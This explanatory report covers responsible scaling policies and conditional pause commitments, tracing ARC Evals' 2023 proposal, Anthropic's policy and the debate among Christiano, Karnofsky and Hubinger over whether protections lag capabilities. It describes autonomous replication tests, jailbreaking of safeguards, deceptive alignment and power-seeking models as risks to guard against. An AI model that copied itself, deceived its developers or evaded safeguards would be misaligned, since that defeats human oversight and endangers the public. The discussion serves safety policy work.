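# Conditional pause commitments and the premise that AI safety measures may lag behind capabilities

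## What did ARC Evals propose in 2023?

On 26 September 2023, ARC Evals, the team that is now METR, made the case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. An RSP is a public statement in which a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and at what point it would have to stop until those protections improve. The company would have to stop only if a model turned out to have a dangerous capability and the protections required for it were not yet in place. Much of the later argument about RSPs has concerned whether those protections would be ready in time, including any assurance that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend.

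### The team and the pause debate

ARC Evals began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes ran the project, with Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers. It carried out capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI, ARC Evals tested models for autonomous replication, meaning whether a model could keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. A tester would put the model in a loop that repeatedly asked for its next action, give it a browser and a remote server, and set it a task such as installing the best available open-source language model on that server. The researchers ran the harmless steps and simulated the risky ones. If the model wrote an email, a researcher intercepted it and replied as the recipient.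 Even the most capable public models seemed unable to complete fairly basic steps, though the team warned that its tests were not yet robust and that it had not fine-tuned the models to overcome their weaknesses.

Such tests don't settle what a company should do when a model passes. The team's home page from before the RSP post suggested voluntary safety standards, perhaps with certification. A model past the replication threshold might need to be well protected against theft, monitored so that unintended actions are caught quickly, and aligned.

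A more prominent proposal was already in circulation by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all key actors, and for a government moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. The labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Kahn (2023) reported the early support on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures. The debate continued in September, when the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collected posts on the costs and benefits of slowing AI down.

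ARC Evals proposed responsible scaling policies (RSPs), in which a company specifies in advance what observation about a model would trigger a pause. Under the letter, the pause would instead start at a set time, and experts would write the protocols while training was paused. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who welcomed the pause campaign but thought it lacked a coherent policy, called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling" in *RSPs are pauses done right*, in October 2023. In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong was willing to call the policies "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead.

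Anthropic (2023) put the first such policy, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published the post that explained the idea. Anthropic, a partner of ARC Evals, designed its commitments in the spirit of the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked the team for substantial advice. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, also credited the Alignment Research Center with first suggesting such policies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months. The British government also took up the idea, under the name that Anthropic used as the title of its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*. According to the dates in METR's list of posts, ARC Evals announced on 19 September that it would leave ARC and become an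 independent organisation. It took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on 4 December.

### The five components

ARC Evals thought a good responsible scaling policy (RSP) should cover five things. Limits are the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be. Protections are the current safeguards the company needs to contain catastrophic risks. Evaluation means the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly. Response is what the company does once a model has passed a limit. Accountability covers how the company ensures it keeps its promises, how outsiders can verify this or notice a failure, where third parties can offer criticism, and what keeps the company from changing the policy hastily or out of sight.

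ARC Evals used "scaling" to include both training bigger models and improving their tools, prompting and fine-tuning, since any of these improvements can bring out abilities that a model did not show before.

The response component of a responsible scaling policy (RSP) includes a conditional pause. If dangerous capabilities exceed the limits and the company cannot improve its protections quickly, it should be prepared to stop improving capabilities until its protections are good enough, and to treat any dangerous model it already has with sufficient caution. If it can improve its protections quickly, it does so and continues. An RSP could therefore be in effect for years without causing a pause. It aims to keep protective measures ahead of dangerous capabilities, and the pause is for cases where this has failed.

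ARC Evals published a companion guide with sample language for each component. Anthropic's policy, published a week before the post, provides a real example of the pause commitment. The company committed to pause scaling, delay the deployment of new models, or both, whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level of capability. The commitment depends on whether safety compliance keeps up with scaling, and includes no deadline or forecast.

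ARC Evals said that an RSP does not replace security work or alignment research, but requires the developer to succeed at them if it wants to continue scaling past a dangerous point. The team did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. It called RSPs a first step that companies could take on their own, with regulation to follow, and made this position more explicit in an edit on 26 October 2023. It also allowed companies to include an exception for situations where less cautious competitors continue scaling.

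### Two illustrations

To show how the parts fit together, ARC Evals worked through two capabilities, both as best guesses in an area of ongoing research.

Biological weapons are one example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon and perhaps cause a pandemic, but few people have that expertise. A language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols in detail would make it widely available. The model's developer would need to use restrictions, monitoring, or very reliable training to refuse to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get this help. The developer would also need information security strong enough to prevent malicious actors from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or getting round the restrictions in some other way.

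If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the existing weights as well as it can and not develop any more models with such capabilities until its security is sufficient. If it has both protections, it can keep deploying the model. ARC Evals wanted to allow this because it expected the dangerous knowledge to come with very beneficial capabilities, for example in medical research.

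The split follows from when each danger begins. People can misuse a model through its ordinary interface only after the company opens that interface, whereas the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. Anthropic's policy draws much the same distinction between deployment risks, which come from using a model, and containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Under that policy, the containment measures determine when the company may train.

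One difficulty with the illustration is that, unless the warning signs come early, a company learns its security is too weak for a model by testing a model it already has. The advice to secure that model's weights as well as possible applies to a company in this position. Its security already lags behind one model's capabilities, and the halt keeps the company from adding to that lag.

The other example, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), came from ARC Evals' own testing. ARA is an AI agent's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles in the real world. The team worried that terrorists or rogue states would use such agents as computer worms more flexible than any before, which could spread by deceiving people as well as by exploiting software flaws. The agents could grow to millions of copies and might improve themselves over time. They might be impractical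 to shut down if they had even a few human supporters.

ARC Evals wrote that, for the time being, handling an ARA-capable model safely requires very good information security, so that neither a malicious actor nor potentially the model itself can get the weights out. It listed assurance of alignment only as an "and/or" requirement "in the longer run". The post does not explain this order, but the reason is probably that security can stop a model from spreading whatever its aims are. Alignment can't fully replace security, since a thief who has the weights of a well-behaved model can retrain it. ARC Evals also sketched a future in which society can cope with replicating models, possibly because very many highly capable AI systems keep one another in check. Alignment would then be indispensable, because that arrangement would require high confidence that the systems doing the checking are aligned.

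ARC Evals proposed that a developer take "decisive action" if ARA capabilities emerge before security or society's defences are strong enough. The developer could restrict the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development while working on risk analysis and mitigation, or do both.

So at this level of capability, whether a developer must pause depends mainly on information security, which is a difficult but familiar problem, and the developer could satisfy the policy without having solved alignment. But for more advanced capabilities, such as automating AI research, ARC Evals thought that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

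### Security, misuse safeguards and alignment

So asking whether the protections are ready means asking several questions. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, distinguished three kinds of protection that are hard enough to need advance commitments. The table gives his account of each, and its last column shows what would be delayed in ARC Evals' two illustrations if that protection were missing.

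| Protection | What it has to achieve | Why it might be late | What its absence holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards | Users cannot draw the dangerous behaviour out of the model | Users can "jailbreak" models, talking them out of their restrictions, and reliable refusal is an open problem | Deployment |
| Security of the weights | Outsiders cannot easily steal the model, even with help from insiders | Strong security may take long planning and a build-up of capacity | Further development of models with the capability |
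| Assurance of alignment | Developers can avoid, detect or counter a model that seeks power against their intentions | The science is young, and it is unclear how or when reliable methods will arrive | In the longer run, reliance on AI systems to keep other AI systems in check |

A company can be ahead on one safety measure and behind on another. Under ARC Evals' proposal, a company with excellent security but unreliable refusals could keep developing models that can help with bioweapons, but could not release them. A company whose model reliably refused such requests but whose security was poor would have to stop developing successors.

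The same protection can also be good enough for one capability and too weak for the next. If a model can guide a novice to a basic chemical or biological weapon, the protections have to stop terrorists and other small groups. Karnofsky's next case is a model that would bring a moderately resourced state's weapons programme up to the level of the best experts. The same kinds of protection then have to withstand state-backed jailbreaks and theft. A developer that had adequate protections in time for the first case could be late for the second, even if it hadn't neglected them.

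Persuasion is an unusual case because protecting against it may require a decision about access rather than new research. Karnofsky proposed watching for a model that makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective. He thought that in some cases the best mitigation might be to let everyone use the model, so that people willing to break the rules gain no advantage.

### The general form

Karnofsky had worked with METR to define RSPs and make the public case for them, so he wrote as an advocate. Earlier in 2024 he had restated the idea in general terms in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. By then the approach had spread beyond policies called RSPs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared detailed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and sixteen companies had agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to test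 their models for severe risks and put the necessary mitigations in place. Karnofsky called what these had in common an if-then commitment: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also promises to delay deployment, development or both if the mitigations would not otherwise be ready in time. In 2023, Amodei had described Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, its tiers of required protections, in if-then terms.

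Karnofsky's main example is again a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The tripwire, or the capability that triggers the commitment, is being able to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, Karnofsky suggests that the person likely has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

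If a model has that capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined actor from getting such advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Until the developer can meet these conditions, it should not deploy or even store the model.

The rule on storage is stricter than the 2023 illustration, where the developer keeps the weights and guards them as best it can. It also makes the pause come earlier, because a developer has little reason to finish a model it isn't allowed to keep. Karnofsky expected the commitment to mean pausing development once there were warning signs that the tripwire was near. Companies could build in a buffer by acting when tests suggest that the capability is close, before it is clearly present.

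He described a range of tests for judging how close a model is, from the most informative to the easiest to run. The ideal experiment would be to give determined novices basic equipment and the model, instruct them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model, but nobody should run it. A laboratory version would use a pathogen that poses similar difficulties but cannot spread between people. Researchers can also have a human expert play the AI over chat, see at which steps the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests.

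Most evaluations in 2024 were even simpler, such as questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is much easier than advising a weapon-maker. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but a good result does not show that a model has reached it.

The safeguards on the "then" side of a commitment also need testing. For misuse safeguards, Karnofsky suggested red-teaming, in which a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, tries to get dangerous behaviour out of the model and certifies the safeguards only if it can't. For security, he pointed to guidelines from RAND, a research organisation, on how well a developer must protect model weights against different kinds of attacker.

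He valued conditional commitments partly because they help companies plan. A company that expects tripwire capabilities by a certain date can work out when its jailbreak defences and security must be ready, and staff those teams accordingly. In the primer's example timeline, more institutions publish voluntary commitments over the next one to two years while early adopters learn what works. Formal standards and outside audits follow, and then regulation, which could conceivably arrive within about two years.

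Karnofsky did not think if-then commitments suited every risk. Harms that build up through many smaller incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and he thought it might be best to notice those and react. In his later paper, one test of a good tripwire is that the mitigations might be hard to achieve. If quick, cheap measures would remove a risk, a company can adopt them as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, and a conditional promise adds nothing. If-then commitments therefore suit capabilities whose protections are very costly, take long preparation, or depend on something not yet invented.

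## How did the advocates describe the chance that protections would come too late?

ARC Evals' post on RSPs described what a company should do if protections came too late, but did not estimate how likely that was. In October 2023, several people who had worked on the idea published their own views, and they were more worried than the post suggested. Some of them would have paused AI development immediately if the whole world could be brought to join. Critics then asked why the post had left these views out.

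### The public case

ARC Evals wrote that an RSP "aims to keep protective measures ahead" of whatever dangerous capabilities AI systems have. This was a goal, and a company that was certain of reaching it would have no use for a promise to pause. ARC Evals wrote hopefully about the first few years, when it thought developers would gain experience in following their own policies. Its examples were running the tests and improving protections to keep pace with capabilities, and it didn't mention practising a pause.

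The team also argued that RSPs make sense whether one's estimate of the risk is high or low. Some people think AI could be extremely dangerous and want something like a moratorium. Others think it is too early to worry about catastrophic capabilities, and that researchers have to keep building more advanced systems to find out what the threats are. If companies tie scaling to sufficiently accurate tests, development should halt where dangerous capabilities appear and continue where the worries were overblown, which is roughly what each group would want if it turned out to be right.

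This argument is about whether dangerous capabilities will appear. People who agree that a dangerous capability is coming could still disagree about whether anyone will know how to handle it when it arrives, and ARC Evals did not directly address that disagreement.

ARC Evals came closest to a forecast when it discussed extreme capabilities, such as an AI that could bring about human extinction, or one that could automate AI research and so reach that point quickly. It thought that sufficient protections for such a system would be "extraordinarily hard" to have. They might depend on major advances in the basic science of AI safety and in information security, and those advances might take a long time that nobody can predict well. ARC Evals therefore suggested an indefinite pause for such cases, lasting until protections had made enough progress, which could take a few years or never happen.

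The paragraph gives a bleak view of protections, but ARC Evals called these capabilities only "imaginable" and did not say when to expect them. A reader who thought they were a century away could agree with the whole paragraph and still expect no pause in their lifetime.

To use the exception, a company with less cautious competitors would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger from its rivals, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The advocates evidently thought that protections could come too late even for a company with a good policy.

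### The revision of 26 October

ARC Evals revised the post a month after publishing it. Some of the changes were small, but they mostly made its claims more modest.

| Subject | September 2023 | 26 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Why people with different views could support RSPs | "A pragmatic middle ground" | "Broad appeal" |
| What RSPs could achieve | They are among the most promising ways to reduce the risk of a major AI catastrophe | If many developers adopt good ones, they significantly reduce risk compared with "business as usual", but voluntary commitments will probably not be enough |
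| What an RSP tells outsiders about a company | The company will in fact notice when scaling becomes too dangerous, and will react properly | Ideally, how likely the company is to notice and react properly |
| What tests contribute | Companies can measure dangers, and people need not argue about how likely they are | Development should stop and continue in the right cases, if the tests are accurate enough |

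The change of heading matters most for the question of a pause. By calling RSPs a middle ground, the September wording presented them as a compromise to settle on instead of a moratorium. "Broad appeal" is a weaker claim, because someone who wants a moratorium can support RSPs as better than nothing and still ask for the moratorium.

ARC Evals gave its reason in a footnote. Readers had worried that people would think the team saw RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that the world could achieve globally and reliably. The footnote is attached to the paragraph on regulation. The team did not separately explain the new heading, but the same worry would account for it. ARC Evals added that its staff held varying views on regulation and pauses, and it linked to statements by Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes.

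The September version also helps to explain why the post contained no forecast. In it, ARC Evals offered RSPs as a way to proceed "rather than arguing over the likelihood of future dangers". An estimate of how likely protections were to fall behind would have restarted that argument, and would probably have lost ARC Evals some of the readers it hoped to persuade. In October ARC Evals dropped the phrase but did not add a forecast.

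### Are protections adequate now?

Three claims about protections are easy to confuse: that they are inadequate now, that they will not be ready in time, and that nobody may ever find them. Someone can believe the first and still be fairly relaxed about the future. In 2023 the main advocates all thought that present protections would be inadequate for much more powerful systems, and several drew conclusions about pausing from this alone.

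In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that AI developers were not prepared to work with very powerful AI. He said they lacked the scientific understanding to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and the security and internal controls even to train them safely. If protections did not improve, he thought, the question would become when to pause development rather than whether to.

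In that last sentence, Christiano was describing what would follow if protections stood still while capabilities advanced. He did not say that protections would stand still or that a pause would happen. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. But he also thought the current risk was low enough that a company or country could justify continuing if it had a good enough plan for detecting and responding to growing risk.

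Christiano thought a pause would reduce risk further if it were global, long-lasting and effectively enforced, and if it covered the production of some kinds of computing hardware. He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone. If chip production continued, developers might catch up quickly afterwards with more hardware, and in the meantime some of the work would move to countries with laxer rules. He thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often cause temporary pauses in practice. For example, they might require additional protections before anyone trained a model larger than those in existence, and some of those protections could take a fairly long time to put in place.

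Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, probably wrote one of the comments under Christiano's post. The comment is unsigned in the surviving copy, but it mentions testing methods "that we helped draft" for Anthropic's policy, and ARC Evals had advised Anthropic on those methods. The commenter agreed with almost everything Christiano had written but was stricter on one point, holding that continued AI development might be defensible for a single company or country but was not sensible for the world as a whole. She (if it was Barnes) saw a chance of maybe one in a thousand that better fine-tuning and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks) could overcome key limitations of AI agents at the time. Given this, she would not be scaling up current systems or releasing them openly if she ran the world.

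One advocate argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of protections coming too late was enough to justify stopping the industry, because so much would be at stake if it happened and nobody was ready for it. She did not predict how quickly protections would improve.

Karnofsky, who had spent months helping to get RSPs adopted, was the most explicit of the advocates. He wrote in a personal capacity, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He favours scientific and technological progress by default, but made an exception for AI. He estimated a risk of between 10 and 90 percent that the world would end up run by misaligned AI, or in a similarly bad state, if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly the course they were on.

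Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now. Regulation would stop people everywhere from making general AI systems more capable than the best existing ones, building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, or developing algorithms that could contribute significantly to greater capability. People could still improve AI at particular tasks, such as resisting attempts to bypass its safety training.

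He had not held this view a few years earlier. He said models had since become advanced enough that researchers could learn a great deal about alignment by studying them. It had also become hard to rule out that a modestly larger model, or a better way of using an existing one, would pose catastrophic risks. He thought developers were far from ready for even the early versions of such models. Their information security in particular was inadequate, and he did not expect a quick fix. If someone stole a model's weights and spread them widely, other people might later find ways to make that model more dangerous, so even slightly larger models added to the risk.

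Karnofsky was not sure that campaigning for a pause would produce the pause he wanted. It might instead produce a partial one that applied only in some countries, or that restricted large training runs while algorithms and hardware kept improving. When such a pause ended, progress could be much faster than it would have been otherwise, and the international race more intense. Badly designed rules might also take the most worried people out of AI development and leave it to those who worried less. He guessed that an American law against training runs larger than current ones would be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could convincingly bound the risks. He guessed that a pause by executive order would probably be bad if the next administration was likely to overturn it, enforcement was patchy, and it did not affect hardware or algorithms. He had low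 confidence in both guesses.

By contrast, Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, did not call for an immediate stop in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He was concerned that nobody yet knew how to test reliably whether a model would try to do something dangerous, as opposed to whether it could. In a later comment, he agreed with a critic that the existing RSPs were insufficient and said that this was not their real disagreement.

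### Will they be ready in time?

Only Karnofsky gave something like a forecast, and only for the scenario in which transformative AI arrives within a few years. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, AI that changes the world as radically as the largest shifts in history. He saw a more than 10 percent chance of this scenario and thought it was not realistic to have sufficient protections in time if it happened.

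Together, these statements imply at least about a one in ten chance that protections would come too late, even without counting slower scenarios. Karnofsky did not make this calculation himself, and he called the timing of such AI very debatable. He had tried to focus on proposals that would make sense even to people who rejected his forecast, which is probably why the forecast appeared under his own name and was not part of the case for RSPs.

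His reasons, much the same as in his 2024 paper, were that strong security can take years to build and that nobody can predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment will come. So a company could budget for security and still not know when it could show that its models were aligned.

Christiano believed that a very good RSP, effectively implemented, could cut the risk dramatically, perhaps tenfold, but he gave no comparable forecast of whether protections would come too late. He thought developers would probably see stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened. Realistic requirements for protections could then lead them either to manage the risk or to pause once their protections were more clearly inadequate. Christiano did not say which outcome was likelier, so his estimate doesn't show how often he expected protections to arrive in time. It would still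 hold if they were usually late, as long as developers actually paused.

When a commenter called the tenfold figure wild, Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination" to regulate AI, not just voluntary promises. He also thought that a tenfold cut would leave a lot of risk. In his view, people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction were not being "responsible", and a more pessimistic person might still put the chance of a global catastrophe above 10 percent even if every developer had a very good RSP. He was therefore unsure about the name "responsible scaling policy", since it could give a false sense of security.

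Anthropic's policy included preliminary guidance for ASL-4, the tier above the one that the company was then preparing for. In his assessment of the policy, Christiano wrote that a company at that tier would need security against motivated states, which he expected to be extremely difficult to achieve, and an affirmative case that its model was safe, which would require new science. He still valued even preliminary policies like Anthropic's because they created urgency around the most important protections and made a pause more likely if developers could not put those protections in place fast enough. He thought developers should plan for a pause and be open about the possibility, although the aim was never to need one.

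Hubinger described one way things might go well, in which timing plays a large part, but he did not claim to expect it by default. In the early stages, developers would mostly rely on capability evaluations to show that their models were too weak to take over from humans, and their safety work would mostly concern security and misuse. All the RSPs would state that nobody yet knew how to show that a model capable of takeover was safe. Governments would then turn the voluntary policies into binding regulation.

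In this scenario, researchers would have solved what Hubinger called understanding-based evaluations by the time regulators had to specify what counts as safe. A developer passes such an evaluation by showing that it understands its model well enough to rule out hidden problems such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while having other aims. Hubinger expected this understanding to come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Developers with potentially dangerous models would then be unable to scale further until they had solved interpretability well enough to pass, which would force them to move people and money from scaling to interpretability.

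So the test has to be ready in time, even if developers can't pass it yet. If they can't yet understand their models, the regulation stops them, which Hubinger counted as part of things going well. But if nobody has worked out what a sufficient test would look like, regulators would have nothing sound to require when they most needed it. He wanted RSPs to leave an explicit gap for these tests, which researchers would fill later.

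Hubinger also thought there would probably be time to improve on weak early policies. A critic had argued that adopting the existing, insufficient policies would do harm. Hubinger thought this argument depended on powerful AI arriving so soon or so suddenly that governments would never get another chance to revise their rules. He considered that pretty unlikely, and expected early rules to make better ones easier to pass. He was more optimistic on this point than Karnofsky.

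### Will anyone ever find them?

These advocates allowed for a very long wait for sufficient protections, though none claimed that such protections were impossible. Karnofsky thought that even decades and a lot of effort might not be enough to prepare for advanced AI. His ideal pause would end once it was clear how to make some further progress with negligible catastrophic risk, and would begin again before anyone went beyond that point. He thought the right course might well be to spend decades either paused or alternating between small increases in scale and further pauses.

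In the discussion under his post, Christiano considered the case where alignment turns out to be extremely difficult. Very good RSPs would then effectively require a much longer pause, and he did not know whether this was feasible even with strong evidence of danger. He thought that a world that had halted a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years over safety would put far more effort into the problem than people usually assume, and might also get much more research out of AI systems under extreme but achievable caution. If researchers still could not solve the problem, they could keep improving their understanding of the risk. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that good enough understanding would let the world hold off on AI development for many years.

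He therefore worried mainly about what people would do after they noticed the danger. He thought the risks would be extremely difficult to manage even once they had appeared, and that almost all of the danger came from failing to manage them.

Hubinger acknowledged that the success he described might not happen. He told a critic that he was not expecting researchers to work out how to build good safety evaluations. His scenario for things going well assumed they would, and he thought every such scenario had to assume something similar, because nobody yet knew how to make things go well. To people who wanted a permanent stop, he suggested RSPs with thresholds that were essentially impossible to meet. He did not think a stop was realistic yet, but expected that RSPs would still be the best way to get one.

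He also argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. A commenter, aaguirre, objected to the assumption that developers would lift the pause "once" the right protections were in place. Developers might reach a point where they clearly did not know how to make the next generation of systems safe, and doing so might be impossible. Aaguirre thought developers might already be at that point. A company that pauses until it believes its models are safe also faces the competitive pressure that drives scaling, so it has reasons to end the pause early. Aaguirre wanted developers to show outside bodies that scaling was safe before they went ahead.

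A company gives up little by promising an indefinite pause if it privately expects to need one for only six months. If the protections take thirty years, the same promise commits it to giving up its main business, and it matters a great deal who judges whether the protections are good enough.

### Should the public case have included this?

While these posts were appearing, some campaigners for a complete stop accused people in AI safety of lying. They wrote that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and that without a stop there was more than a 10 percent chance that everyone would die. They claimed that many AI safety researchers privately believed this but were much louder in their support for RSPs. They said their own efforts to inform people kept running into the opposite message as a result.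 They complained in particular about Christiano's silence, but a commenter pointed out that he had published his views on a pause the same day.

One reply was that the campaigners had misjudged what RSP supporters believed. A commenter gave rough personal estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, with a warning that they were not well considered:

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
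| Overall estimate | 35% |
| An executive order pauses scaling in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator gains legal power in 2024 to require something like RSPs, with safety arguments | 5% |
| Full international coordination pauses all AI progress for ten years or more, starting with hardware | 3% |

Part of each improvement arises because a world able to do these things would probably also be handling AI better in other ways. Someone with these numbers has no need to hide a preference for a pause, because good regulation is nearly as good as the most ambitious pause and much better than a weak one. But the 5 percent figure applies to legally enforced rules, so it doesn't support voluntary policies on their own, which companies were being asked to adopt.

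The same commenter conceded that it would have been better for ARC Evals to note that its conclusion wasn't entirely obvious, though the omission did not seem a huge error. The critic in that exchange thought the September wording suggested that a pause was not a sensible goal, and that ARC Evals had offered no argument for this. The critic would have been content with a sentence saying that the choice between RSPs and a pause was complex and needed more analysis.

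Other people made the complaint more gently. A commenter named Akash was glad that Karnofsky had clearly said regulation was necessary. He wished ARC Evals and Anthropic had been as clear, and would have criticised their posts less if they had. Another commenter asked that the ARC Evals post open with something like Karnofsky's statement that he would pause now. Karnofsky replied that the team had made some edits in this direction, and pointed to the footnote.

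A commenter on Christiano's post wanted his point about a pause "shouted from the rooftops". The commenter expected the public to hear the phrase "responsible scaling policy" and conclude that pushing ahead was as safe as it could be. Someone replied that researchers should be clear about the risks but shouldn't have to endorse policies that would only work in theory. This person thought political causes had suffered when scientists were pressured to back the most extreme solution, and argued that climate scientists would not help their cause by all calling for an end to capitalism, even if ending it would stop climate change.

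The reply was that an organisation can say a policy would solve the problem without endorsing it, and can state both its ideal policy and the one it is pushing for in the same sentence. On this view, if ARC Evals agreed that a sufficiently good pause would be the ideal solution, it should have said so in its post, and companies should say so in their RSPs. Otherwise people with influence over policy might never learn that experts believed this and doubted only whether anyone could achieve such a pause.

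Critics also disliked the language of compromise, which Karnofsky had used as well. He called RSPs a robustly good compromise with people who disagreed with him, whether because they thought the risks far-fetched, expected safety work to keep up, or cared more about American leadership in AI. One critic answered that these people were all more optimistic than Karnofsky, and that he had left out those who wanted more caution. Another wrote that if someone wants to kill you, you do not negotiate over how many limbs they may take. Karnofsky accepted that he had been thinking of people who wanted less caution, because compromise with them seemed most likely to lead to progress. He thought that being a compromise counted in a proposal's favour but was not decisive.

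One critic would have had more sympathy for RSPs if their supporters had said that a moratorium or a licensing regime would be great, and that RSPs might be useful in the meantime. Hubinger said he definitely agreed with that position, and he did not think RSPs were enough on their own.

Some supporters did not prefer a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 October 2023 that simply stopping indefinitely or for a set period did not make much sense to him, although he had some sympathy with the fear behind the idea. Adam Scholl, another commenter on Hubinger's post, quoted Amodei as saying in the same interview that Anthropic's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this as evidence that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they constrained scaling so little.

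The accusation of lying therefore seems too strong. Christiano and Karnofsky wanted a kind of pause that they thought the world was unlikely to agree to, and were unsure about the kinds it might accept. Both said so publicly within weeks of the original post, and ARC Evals could not have announced a single preference for its staff because they disagreed with one another. The milder complaint holds up better, because ARC Evals had called its proposal a middle ground without discussing the alternative that two of its advisers and probably its head would have preferred in an ideal world. The October revision made it clear that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, but readers still had to follow the links in a footnote to learn what these people thought of a pause. The revised post did not include Karnofsky's view that protections could not realistically be ready if transformative AI came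 within a few years.

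## Does a conditional pause require pessimism, or only uncertainty?

The main advocates of RSPs worried that protections would come too late, but a company can reasonably promise a conditional pause without sharing that worry. It only has to think that a lag might happen and that a pause would then be worth its downsides. Beliefs about protections still matter, because they determine how long the pause would last. A strong pessimist may prefer to pause straight away.

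### A simple model

The illustrative model below is original to this report and uses invented numbers. A company is deciding whether to promise to pause if a dangerous capability arrives before the protections against it.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | Chance of a lag |
| D | Expected length of the pause in years, if there is a lag |
| k | Cost of each year of pausing |
| L | Expected loss from going on without protections during a lag |
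| s | Share of that loss that a pause prevents |
| d | Chance that testing notices the danger |
| F | Fixed cost of testing and preparing |

The company pays F whatever happens. With probability q × d, there is a lag and the company notices it. The pause then saves s × L and costs k × D. In all other cases the company carries on as it would have without the promise. On average, the commitment pays if:

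q × d × (s × L − k × D) > F

To work out q and D, suppose that the capability and the protections each have a constant chance of arriving at any moment (an exponential waiting time). If the capability takes c years on average and the protections take p years, the capability comes first with probability p ÷ (c + p). If it does, the pause lasts p years on average, because under this assumption the years already spent on the problem don't shorten the remaining wait.

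Suppose three people disagree about the timing. They agree that the danger would cause a loss of 100 units and that a year of pausing would cause a loss of 5. At first, they also assume that a pause prevents the whole loss and that tests always detect the danger, so s and d are both 1.

| | Optimist | Undecided | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average years to the capability | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average years to protections | 2 | 4 | 20 |
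| Chance of a lag | 25% | 50% | 91% |
| Expected length of pause | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| Value of committing, before subtracting F | 22.5 | 40 | 0 |
| The same if L is 1,000 | 247.5 | 490 | 818 |
| The same if L is 100 and s is 0.1 | 0 | −5 | −82 |

When L is 100, the undecided person gains most from the commitment. The optimist gains more than half as much, despite expecting protections to arrive four years before the capability. The pessimist gains nothing, because a twenty-year pause causes as much loss as it prevents.

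So pessimism about protections can weaken the case for a conditional pause. The pessimist has a strong reason to commit only if the potential harm is also much greater than the harm from waiting. With L at 1,000, the commitment is worth 818 to the pessimist, far more than to the others. Karnofsky was pessimistic in both ways, since he doubted that protections would be ready and thought misaligned AI could end up running the world.

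If F is small, a small chance of a lag is enough to justify the commitment. If a pause would last four years, catching a lag is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If F, which covers testing and preparation, is 2, the company should commit whenever it puts the chance of a lag above 2.5 percent. A company that is 97 percent sure protections will be ready should therefore still commit. If F is 20, the chance has to be above 25 percent.

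False alarms are also a cost. ARC Evals warned that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. In this example, a 50% chance of one needless year-long pause would add 2.5 to the fixed cost of 2, more than doubling it.

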